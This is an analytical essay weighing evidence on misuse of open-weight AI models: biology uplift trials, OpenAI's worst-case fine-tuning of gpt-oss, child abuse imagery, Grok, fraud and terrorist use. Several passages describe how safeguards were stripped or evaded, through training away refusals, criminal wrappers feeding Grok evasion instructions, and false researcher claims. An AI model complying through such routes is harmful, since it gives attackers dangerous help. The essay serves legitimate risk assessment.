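The best evidence comes from Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received training only in safety and, before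 random assignment, in how to use a chatbot.

The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. These included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. All were closed models, but the companies' safety filters were off, so the participants were closer to having an equally good open model than to being ordinary customers.

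The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

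The interval is so wide because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter.

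There were signs of such an effect. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The researchers also tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the people with models. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that having a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

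Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with models thought less of the models by the end than they had in the second week.

The trial was easier than a real attack because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder because participants could not ask another person for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

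### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A later study of the same participants makes the result less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

They focused on the DNA task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which a person or a model can do on a computer. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right pieces, but only 12 went on to make the correct product, which looked like a failure of laboratory skill.

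Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks, however, that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 had any chance of success, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

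According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial would probably find a larger effect. It is hard to guess how much larger, because the DNA task was only one of three that participants had to complete, and a model that picks the right DNA still can't do the physical lab work.

### Trials of planning

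*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of attack planning, which covered chemistry as well as biology. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The 527 participants had some relevant education but no degree in the field. Each wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with a fixed target and budget. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, and they tested an unreleased model that they do not name.

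Some participants had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted the model's help as "material" only if it produced a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one.

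Only the radiological plans met that standard. Of the four fields, biology showed the least effect. In chemistry, the model improved some practical parts of revised plans, such as avoiding detection, but not the science. Two panels of experts estimated how likely a plan written with the model was to cause mass casualties. The lower of the two panels' averages was 2.6% for biology and 11% for chemistry.

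The standard was strict, so a field could show some benefit and still fail to meet it. The percentages are also opinions about plans that nobody carried out. Still, this is the best public evidence on chemistry, where researchers have published far less than on biology.

Gupta and colleagues report that after the radiological result, the developer trained the model further and updated its content filter, and that a second test no longer found the problem. Anyone with the model's weights could have reversed that training and run the model without the filter.

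In 2024, RAND published the results of a much smaller exercise of this kind, which people still cite as evidence that models do not help. According to a summary by Gupta and colleagues, fifteen teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been detectable. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the exercise is now mainly of historical interest.

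### Tests on a computer

Models help beginners much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio. Participants could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

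| Test | Novices with the internet | Novices with models | Experts with the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Novices with models had an accuracy of a little over 17%, compared with about 5% for the others, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The headline result was that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, which slightly exaggerates the change.

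The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks. Only ten novices took the question-and-answer tests, though each answered many questions. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had what Zhang and colleagues describe as ample time. On a third test, which covered general molecular biology, the experts still scored higher than the novices, 32.5% to 25.3%.

Models made no clear difference in one task, a long virology design problem for which the researchers gave everyone the published paper it was based on. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. The result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it fits the idea that much of a model's value comes from finding the right source and pointing out what matters in it, which a patient person with a library can also do, only more slowly.

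The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That was in early 2025, months before the laboratory trial in which o3 and its rivals made little difference to who finished. A test question includes the relevant facts, but a beginner whose cells have died has to notice what went wrong, describe it properly and recognise a bad answer.

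### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

These trials relied mainly on closed models. The most careful study of an open model before its release is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, because testing only the safety-trained version would have missed what an attacker could do with the weights.

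They imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first used OpenAI's own training methods to reward gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. It then refused almost none of them, and with some care they avoided any loss in its general ability. Next, they trained it to research biological questions on the web and gave it specialist biology data, some of which a novice could not have put together.

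OpenAI compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse. It chose o3 because it had judged that model to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

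The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. The researchers thought the main weakness was in general skills, such as managing time and using tools, that gpt-oss had already trained on extensively.

The altered gpt-oss was usually the best open model at biology, but often by a small margin. On most of the tests, another open model already did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available. OpenAI says this conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

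The method was much better than asking a finished model harmful questions and counting the refusals. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and two of its choices affect the comparison in opposite directions. It gave the rival open models no harmful training, which made gpt-oss look like a bigger step beyond them than it was. It also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused and that the public could not use. The release may have added more than the comparison suggests for someone who could get only partial help from the ordinary o3.

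### Why that result does not cover the open models of 2026

OpenAI's conclusion applied to one model in August 2025, compared with others available at the time. Open models have improved a great deal since then. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, Beam, gives some idea of their progress in biology. It compares 13 open models on a 200-question test of molecular biology. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it picks every correct statement and no others.

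| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert biologists (a score above their median) | 33% |
| Lowest of the 13 open models | 43.2% |
| Beam | 48.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 59.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.3% |

All 13 models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, did better than the typical expert. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same test to models working alone, the models scored 49.2%. The two studies may have used slightly different questions and settings, so a ten-point difference is only approximate. Still, the best open models of late 2026 appear to know more molecular biology than the closed models that people used in the 2025 trials.

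Reflection AI warns that the test measures the ability to answer questions, not to plan or carry out experiments, so these models would not necessarily help a novice more in the lab. A general score can also miss the most worrying changes. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many test questions no longer distinguish good models from better ones, and that recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

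OpenAI's own classification supports the same conclusion. When it released gpt-oss, it was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High biological capability. If open models trail closed ones in biology by no more than a year, as they have on other tests, the best of them reached that level during 2026, without the monitoring and filters that OpenAI put around ChatGPT Agent. This is only an inference, but a more plausible starting point than assuming nothing has changed since gpt-oss.

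Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small increases in risk could still reach a dangerous level, and advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the added risk. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", meaning no material increase compared with similar open models. That seems fair, since seven open models score higher than Beam on the molecular biology test, but the rating gives little information about whether those seven are safe.

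### What nobody has tested in public

Developers of the strongest open models have published much less than OpenAI did. No one appears to have published a study that involved training Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 to be as harmful as possible in biology and then measuring the result. No one has published a laboratory trial in which novices used an open-weight model, either.

The tests of GLM-5.2 also don't show whether it could help someone make a weapon. CAISI did not check whether the model's answers about biology were right, and SaferAI's finding that it did not refuse doesn't show that its answers would be useful.

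Meta tested its open model, Code World Model, for biological and chemical risk before releasing it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers scientific knowledge, experiment design and private tests of more dangerous work. Meta concluded that release was unlikely to increase the risk of less skilled people gaining medium-impact weapons or highly skilled people gaining high-impact ones. That may well be right for a model built mainly for programming, but it can't be assumed to hold for a stronger general model. Most of the tests also concerned biology rather than chemistry.

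### The dispute over laboratory skill

Sceptics have a reasonable case. The science is already in journals and textbooks, and the control groups in these trials had access to all of it. Practical skill takes time to acquire, and materials are hard to get without attracting attention. Past attackers have mostly failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s killed nobody. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it might have.

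Those failures are reassuring only if their causes remain. A good model might have helped a group that failed because it misunderstood the science or could not work out why an experiment had gone wrong, but it would have made less difference to one that failed because its members quarrelled or could not spread the material effectively.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argue that people rely too heavily on would-be attackers' inexperience as a defence. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The group, with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, say that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic skills.

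Active Site's results partly support them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it. This skill was therefore less of a barrier than experts had thought, but the result also weakens the case against AI models, since most of those participants did not need one. Nearly everyone in both groups failed at assembling DNA and at producing a virus.

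The two sides also tend to have different attackers in mind. A complete beginner needs help with everything, while a trained biologist already has practical skills, and perhaps a laboratory, and may lack only some specialist knowledge, which is what a model supplies best. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can judge a model's suggestions and ask better questions, while novices may not notice when an answer is wrong. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, all five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September involved scientists. Relatively few people have that training, and hardly any of them want to hurt anyone, but we can learn little about the few who might from trials of novices.

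Critics of open release also argue that a single successful attack could be catastrophic. This argument is much stronger for contagious diseases than for chemical weapons. A chemical attack harms people nearby, and harming more people requires more of the substance. A contagious disease can spread far beyond its original victims, and vaccines take months to develop and distribute. A small increase in the very small probability of an attack may therefore be acceptable for chemical weapons but not for contagious diseases. This is a good reason to assess the two separately, though most public debate treats them as a single risk.

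### What each side would have to show

Sceptics could make their case much stronger by repeating Active Site's trial with one of the best open models of 2026, after removing its refusals. If 6.6% of participants succeed with the internet alone, the trial would need roughly 500 people, over three times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If the group with the model still finished no more often than the group with only the internet, that would be solid evidence that the need for laboratory skill protects us from novices. People with some biological training would need a separate trial.

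Critics need to show that people complete more of the practical work with an open model, because high test scores have not reliably predicted this. They also need to compare open models with closed services, not only with search engines, because an open model might add little for someone who can already get the same advice from a closed service by disguising their questions. Finally, they would have to explain how an attacker gets the materials and delivers the weapon, which none of these trials tested in practice.

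Even a large effect in the laboratory might produce a much smaller change in the danger to the public. Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions about its trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the institute's paper, reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. This estimate is a judgement, and there is reason to treat it with caution. Before they saw the trial's results, experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models to finish the central tasks, but only 5.2% did.

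The time that trials take adds to these difficulties. Active Site's results came out in February 2026, six months after its participants finished. If researchers begin a similar trial on the day a developer publishes a model's weights, a stronger open model will probably have replaced that one before they report, and the weights will have been public throughout.

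## What does the record of sexual images, fraud and terrorist use show?

People have already used AI to make sexual images of children and of women who never agreed to it, to impersonate others for money, and to spread propaganda. Former members of at least one terrorist group say AI helped them plan attacks. This evidence comes from real cases, unlike most of the evidence on biological weapons. The main dispute is whether the offenders needed an open model.

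### Sexual abuse images of children

The best records come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to remove them. Its analysts have monitored AI-generated abuse images since early 2023. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make them.

An image model is trained on billions of captioned pictures and can combine things that never appeared together in them. It may therefore be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. Researchers did find abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train several early open image models. Someone who runs a model on their own computer avoids a host's filters and monitoring.

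Offenders can also adapt an open model by training a small add-on file that makes it depict a particular person or act. This takes little skill and only a home computer, and the files are easy to share privately. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 adapted models on one dark-web forum. Some depicted known abuse victims, and others depicted child actors, influencers or young athletes. One victim, whom the IWF calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained add-ons on photographs her abuser took when she was a small child, and anyone can download these add-ons for free.

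Some of these forums warn members not to use hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and ban people who try. Members worry that the company will keep records and that the police will trace them. This is unusually good evidence that monitoring deters people, because the offenders were advising each other and had no reason to mislead. Saxe made the same argument about hackers, but had no comparable evidence. Forum members are probably more careful than most offenders, though, so their preferences may not be typical.

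#### What the counts show

The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as criminal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 figure as 4,512.

But the IWF's analysts assessed fewer still images in 2025 than in 2024. The totals in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* imply that they assessed about 7,000 images and videos in 2024, only 13 of them videos. In 2025 they assessed 8,029, of which 3,443 were videos. The 26,385% rise in videos therefore came in a year when the combined total rose by about 15%. Offenders seem to have moved from pictures to video. Of the AI videos, 65% were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

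The counts depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. They also miss some images, because analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this. As the images become more realistic, analysts are more likely to count them as photographs. AI-generated material is still a small part of the abuse material the IWF handles.

None of these figures separates open models from closed ones. A file sometimes contains a record of the model and add-ons that produced it, but offenders can delete that record. The IWF says several open video models came out in 2025 and "instantly" became popular with offenders, which may help explain the rise in videos. It adds that this is based on its analysts' observations rather than recorded data. The timing and the forum discussions both suggest that offenders used open models, but nobody can say what share of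 the images came from them.

#### Children who never visit such forums

Much of the harm happens outside the dark web. In a study of 11 countries by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the children's charity network ECPAT, at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward in 2023 as victims of "nudify" apps, which produce a fake nude from an ordinary photograph. Investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images.

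British children can report sexual images of themselves through the Report Remove service. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

The operator of a nudify app needs a model, and can avoid a provider's rules by running an open one. Open models may therefore contribute to the images a schoolboy makes with the app, even though he doesn't need the weights himself and may never have heard of them. How often they do is unknown, because victims' reports describe the images and not the software behind the app.

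Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to produce abuse images. The law targets people who make and share the add-ons, and leaves developers free to publish general image models. It may deter sellers who advertise openly, but it is hard to enforce against someone who trains an add-on at home and shares it through encrypted messages.

### The Grok images

The largest known burst of sexual images came from Grok, a hosted chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began asking the account to undress women and children in real photographs. It posted the results publicly, often under the victim's own picture.

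Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women, after using two AI models to examine 525,000 of them and checking a selection by hand.

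The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a higher estimate of about three million sexualised images. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 images, of which it classified 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests a total of about 23,000, though chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

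Comparing those 23,000 images with the IWF's 6,310 does not show that Grok did more harm than every open model. The group counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, while the IWF counts only images that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse. Grok also posted its images in public, where researchers could sample them, unlike pictures that people make on their own computers.

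The case still shows that keeping a model on a company's servers is not enough to prevent this harm. xAI had all the controls a host can have but did not use them until governments and victims complained. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) describes the reaction, and Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations.

Once xAI acted, it made a difference within days. On 8 January X restricted image-making through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X said the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards, and that its separate app and website still made sexual images in private. A regulator could press xAI to close those gaps, but xAI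 could not close them in a model that people had already downloaded.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models posed a considerable added risk of fake sexual images. Grok shows that a hosted model can pose nearly as much risk as an open one for pictures of women in bikinis if its host is careless. But advice on the forums suggests that open models still pose a much greater risk for the most extreme images of children.

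### Fraud and impersonation

Known cases of fraud and impersonation involve both open and closed models, and it is often unclear which kind was used. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues, including the company's finance chief. Nobody has publicly identified the software used.

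That January, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said he had used ElevenLabs, a hosted voice service. Investigators identified the people responsible, and the US communications regulator fined the political consultant who ordered the calls $6 million.

Criminals who want a chatbot to write deceptive emails seem to use whichever model will do it, open or closed. WormGPT, which its maker began selling to criminals in 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two newer products with the same name. One appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other passed its customers' requests to Grok with instructions meant to get round its safeguards.

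A scam email looks much like an honest one, so a company that hosts a model can't easily stop the model from writing one. Writing one also doesn't take a very capable model. Open models help a fraudster mainly by removing the risk of a ban, which matters most to someone who sends a huge number of messages. The fraudster still has to find victims and collect the money without getting caught.

### GPT-4chan and propaganda

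GPT-J was also the starting point for an early experiment in retraining a released model on hateful text. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned it on millions of posts from /pol/, a politics board known for racism and extremism on the website 4chan. Academics had already published the posts as a dataset, so he did not have to collect them. He called the result GPT-4chan and let it post on the board without revealing that it was a machine. Many users argued with it as though it were a person.

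Kilcher also published the weights on Hugging Face. The site restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning what he had done.

GPT-4chan showed that one person could combine a public model with a public dataset and produce a convincing imitation of an extremist. It is much weaker evidence of harm, because the board was already full of such posts and there is no sign that the model persuaded anyone. Kilcher was able to train the model in 2022 without a closed provider, which could have refused to train it on those posts.

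Terrorist groups can use AI to write and translate quickly. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among their most important uses of AI, and that they will rely on commercial models and open tools rather than build advanced models themselves. Closed models can do much of the propaganda and recruitment work because a request to translate a speech or improve a poster need not mention terrorism.

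### How models answer requests about terrorism

In a pilot test of 27 models, Tech Against Terrorism found that about a third of the answers gave more help than an ordinary web search would. It graded nearly 2,500 answers, but they covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list.

The testers asked each question once and did not try again after a refusal. A persistent user would probably have got more help. They also varied the stated reason for the request while keeping its technical content the same:

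| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Model complied when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Model complied when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Model refused completely, across all requests | 57% |
| Model gave a warning and then answered anyway, across all requests | 15% |

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning operations and running them autonomously. Developers had apparently focused on blocking the most obvious requests.

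The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, so openness did not separate the safest models from the rest. The test included only four closed models, too few for a general comparison to mean much. Falcon3 was tested as its developer released it, but the two models whose safeguards someone had removed complied with most or all requests, and anyone with Falcon3's weights can try to remove its safeguards too.

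The test also can't show how much the answers would have helped a real attacker. Tech Against Terrorism separately lists more than 30 plots and attacks in which someone used AI as a practical assistant. It links them to more than 70 deaths, but those people might have died even if the attackers had not used AI.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The most detailed account of a terrorist group's use of AI is Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, did fieldwork in north-east Nigeria. Her study draws mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* (Mohammed, 2026).

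*Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) cites people who said that AI had helped with bomb-making, planning and propaganda, and that foreign operatives had taught them to use chatbots on laptops with software to hide their identity and location. *Boko Haram's AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat* (2026) reports that fighters also used AI to repair weapons, translate technical information and modify motorcycles to cross defensive trenches.

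Gallo (2026), in *Boko Haram e chatbot, il rapporto Cambridge sull'uso dell'IA*, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all closed services from American companies, among the tools Boko Haram fighters used. The fighters also used Chinese chatbots. Some Chinese companies publish the weights of the models behind their chatbots, but a fighter who opens the company's app is using a hosted service.

These are former members' recollections, which the companies' records could confirm or contradict. The interviews don't show whether the group's attacks became more successful, or whether a mechanic or an instructional video would have been as useful. They are better evidence of which tools the group chose. It was at war, had foreign trainers and had good reason to fear surveillance, yet it apparently found hosted chatbots good enough and safe enough to use.

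The companies say they have since strengthened their protections. If those protections work, groups like Boko Haram will have more reason to switch to open models. Boko Haram's past use of closed services is therefore a poor guide to what it would do if those services became harder to misuse.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is more sceptical, arguing that many of the expected threats are still hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt. Boko Haram's motorcycles fit that description, but so does a small open model without safeguards, which is free to download and leaves no records for a company to inspect. The preference for simple tools is therefore a good reason to doubt that terrorists will soon run the largest models, but it doesn't justify ignoring the small ones.

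### Predictions about a first major attack

Juelich also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It describes two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may happen.

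Making the predictions in advance is useful because both sides will be tempted to say that an attack proved them right. Critics will blame open weights if the attacker had an open model on a laptop, even if the model did nothing that a search engine could not. Defenders of open models will point to any closed service the attacker used, even if it refused the important requests. To settle this, investigators would have to publish which model the attacker used for each step, whether anyone had removed its safeguards, and what a closed service would have answered.

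The predictions concern how such an attack may happen, so they are not evidence that one is likely, and a year without an attack would neither confirm nor refute them.

### Which harms depend on open models

Abuse images of particular children, made in private by people who fear the police, depend most clearly on open models. Without published weights for a capable image model, these offenders would have had to use services they consider too dangerous. Fake nudes of classmates and celebrities depend much less on open models, because a carelessly run online service can supply them to millions of people. Fraud, propaganda and the help that Boko Haram described would continue without open models, though some offenders would lose accounts and a few would get caught.

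AI-generated sexual images of children are the harm that depends most on openness, and withholding the next model would not undo it because offenders already have the image models. Withholding new image and video generators, some of which can run on a home computer, might prevent new forms of abuse, as the rapid adoption of open video models in 2025 suggests. But most of the argument over open weights concerns language models such as Kimi K3, and keeping those closed would do almost nothing to protect these children.

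## What do released training data and ratings systems add to the danger?

The weights, the training data and the ratings are useful to different people, though objections to open release often treat them as one thing. The weights are a working model, so someone who has them needs data or ratings only to change it. People without the weights can read the data, but they have to pay for training to turn it into a model.

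### Harmful material in a dataset

Some data is harmful even if nobody trains on it. LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train several early image models, lists web addresses and captions for billions of online pictures. In December 2023, Stanford University researchers reported that some of the addresses led to child abuse images, including hundreds already known to be illegal (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* gives a total of 3,226 suspected cases, of which people outside Stanford had confirmed 1,008.

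Before this discovery, according to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers had thought that image models produced sexual abuse images of children only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. Some models had probably learned from images of real abuse as well. LAION, the organisation that made the dataset, withdrew it. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that it returned the following year with thousands of links removed.

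An offender could have searched the index for illegal pictures, but such pictures made up fewer than one in a million entries. Withdrawing an index also works better than withdrawing weights, because the addresses in old copies stop working once the websites delete the pictures. However, cleaning the dataset doesn't change models already trained on it.

Most of the text that language models are trained on is already on the public web, so publishing a copy mostly saves people the trouble of collecting it. A developer would add more danger by publishing private documents, or a collection already sorted by how dangerous each document is.

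### What it costs to turn data into a model

Someone who has a language model's training data but not its weights would have to repeat the pre-training. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six calculations per weight for each token in the training data. Predicting a token takes about two of those calculations, and adjusting the weights afterwards takes about four.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $4 an hour and does roughly 1.2 billion billion useful calculations in that time. At that rate, one training run for each of these models would cost about as much as this:

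| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Rough cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' study | 3 billion | 315 billion | $19,000 |
| Evo 2, which learned from DNA | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | $7 million |
| Llama 3, 70-billion version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | $21 million |

These estimates leave out staff, failed attempts and fine-tuning. Even a criminal who could raise $21 million would get a language model from 2024, when much better ones are free to download. A government could afford the computing, but it could also collect web text itself. Publishing a large language model's pre-training data therefore adds very little to what either can do.

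Small, specialised datasets are more worrying, because anyone with an open model can cheaply fine-tune it on them, as Kilcher did to make GPT-4chan. The most worrying dataset would be hard to collect and would let a model learn something it could not learn from the web. OpenAI used some data of this kind when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous in biology.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Biology is the strongest case for withholding data. Specialised biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and some are small enough for a university group to train from scratch. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 46% of the models it examined shared their training data. Excluding large language models, only 1.4% of the biological models had any documented safeguards.

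Evo 2 is one of the few models with a safeguard. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that they trained it on DNA from all the main branches of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants, animals and people. The finished model was poor at predicting the genetic sequences of those viruses. Its predictions of how mutations affect the proteins of viruses that infect humans also had no correlation with laboratory measurements.

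The Evo 2 team then published the weights, the code and the whole training dataset. The dataset did not contain the missing viruses, so it could not help a misuser with them. But the team also said which viruses it had left out, and scientists have shared virus sequences in public databases for decades. Somebody with Evo 2's weights could therefore find suitable sequences and train the model further on them. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that this restored some of the missing ability, although on one test the retrained model did only slightly better than chance.

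That result didn't show how good Evo 2 would have been if its developers had never excluded the viruses. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, answered the equivalent question for protein models by training matching pairs at five sizes, from 8 million weights to 3 billion. They trained one model in each pair on the full data and the other on the same data without viral proteins.

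Excluding viral proteins from the training data worked as intended. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the full-data models. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much. The researchers then continued training the filtered models on the excluded viral proteins. Even the largest model recovered its lost performance on viral proteins for less than $80 of computing, though it became slightly worse on other proteins.

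According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited this kind of filtering as a reason they could safely publish weights. The $80 result greatly weakens that argument when the missing data is public. The figure leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which was low in this case but would be high if the data were secret.

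Maiwald and colleagues did not measure whether the models could help anyone cause harm. They tested only one family of models, and some others perform better on viruses. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that large biological models still predict the effects of viral mutations poorly. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that today's models are dangerous, though they are good evidence that data controls a model's abilities.

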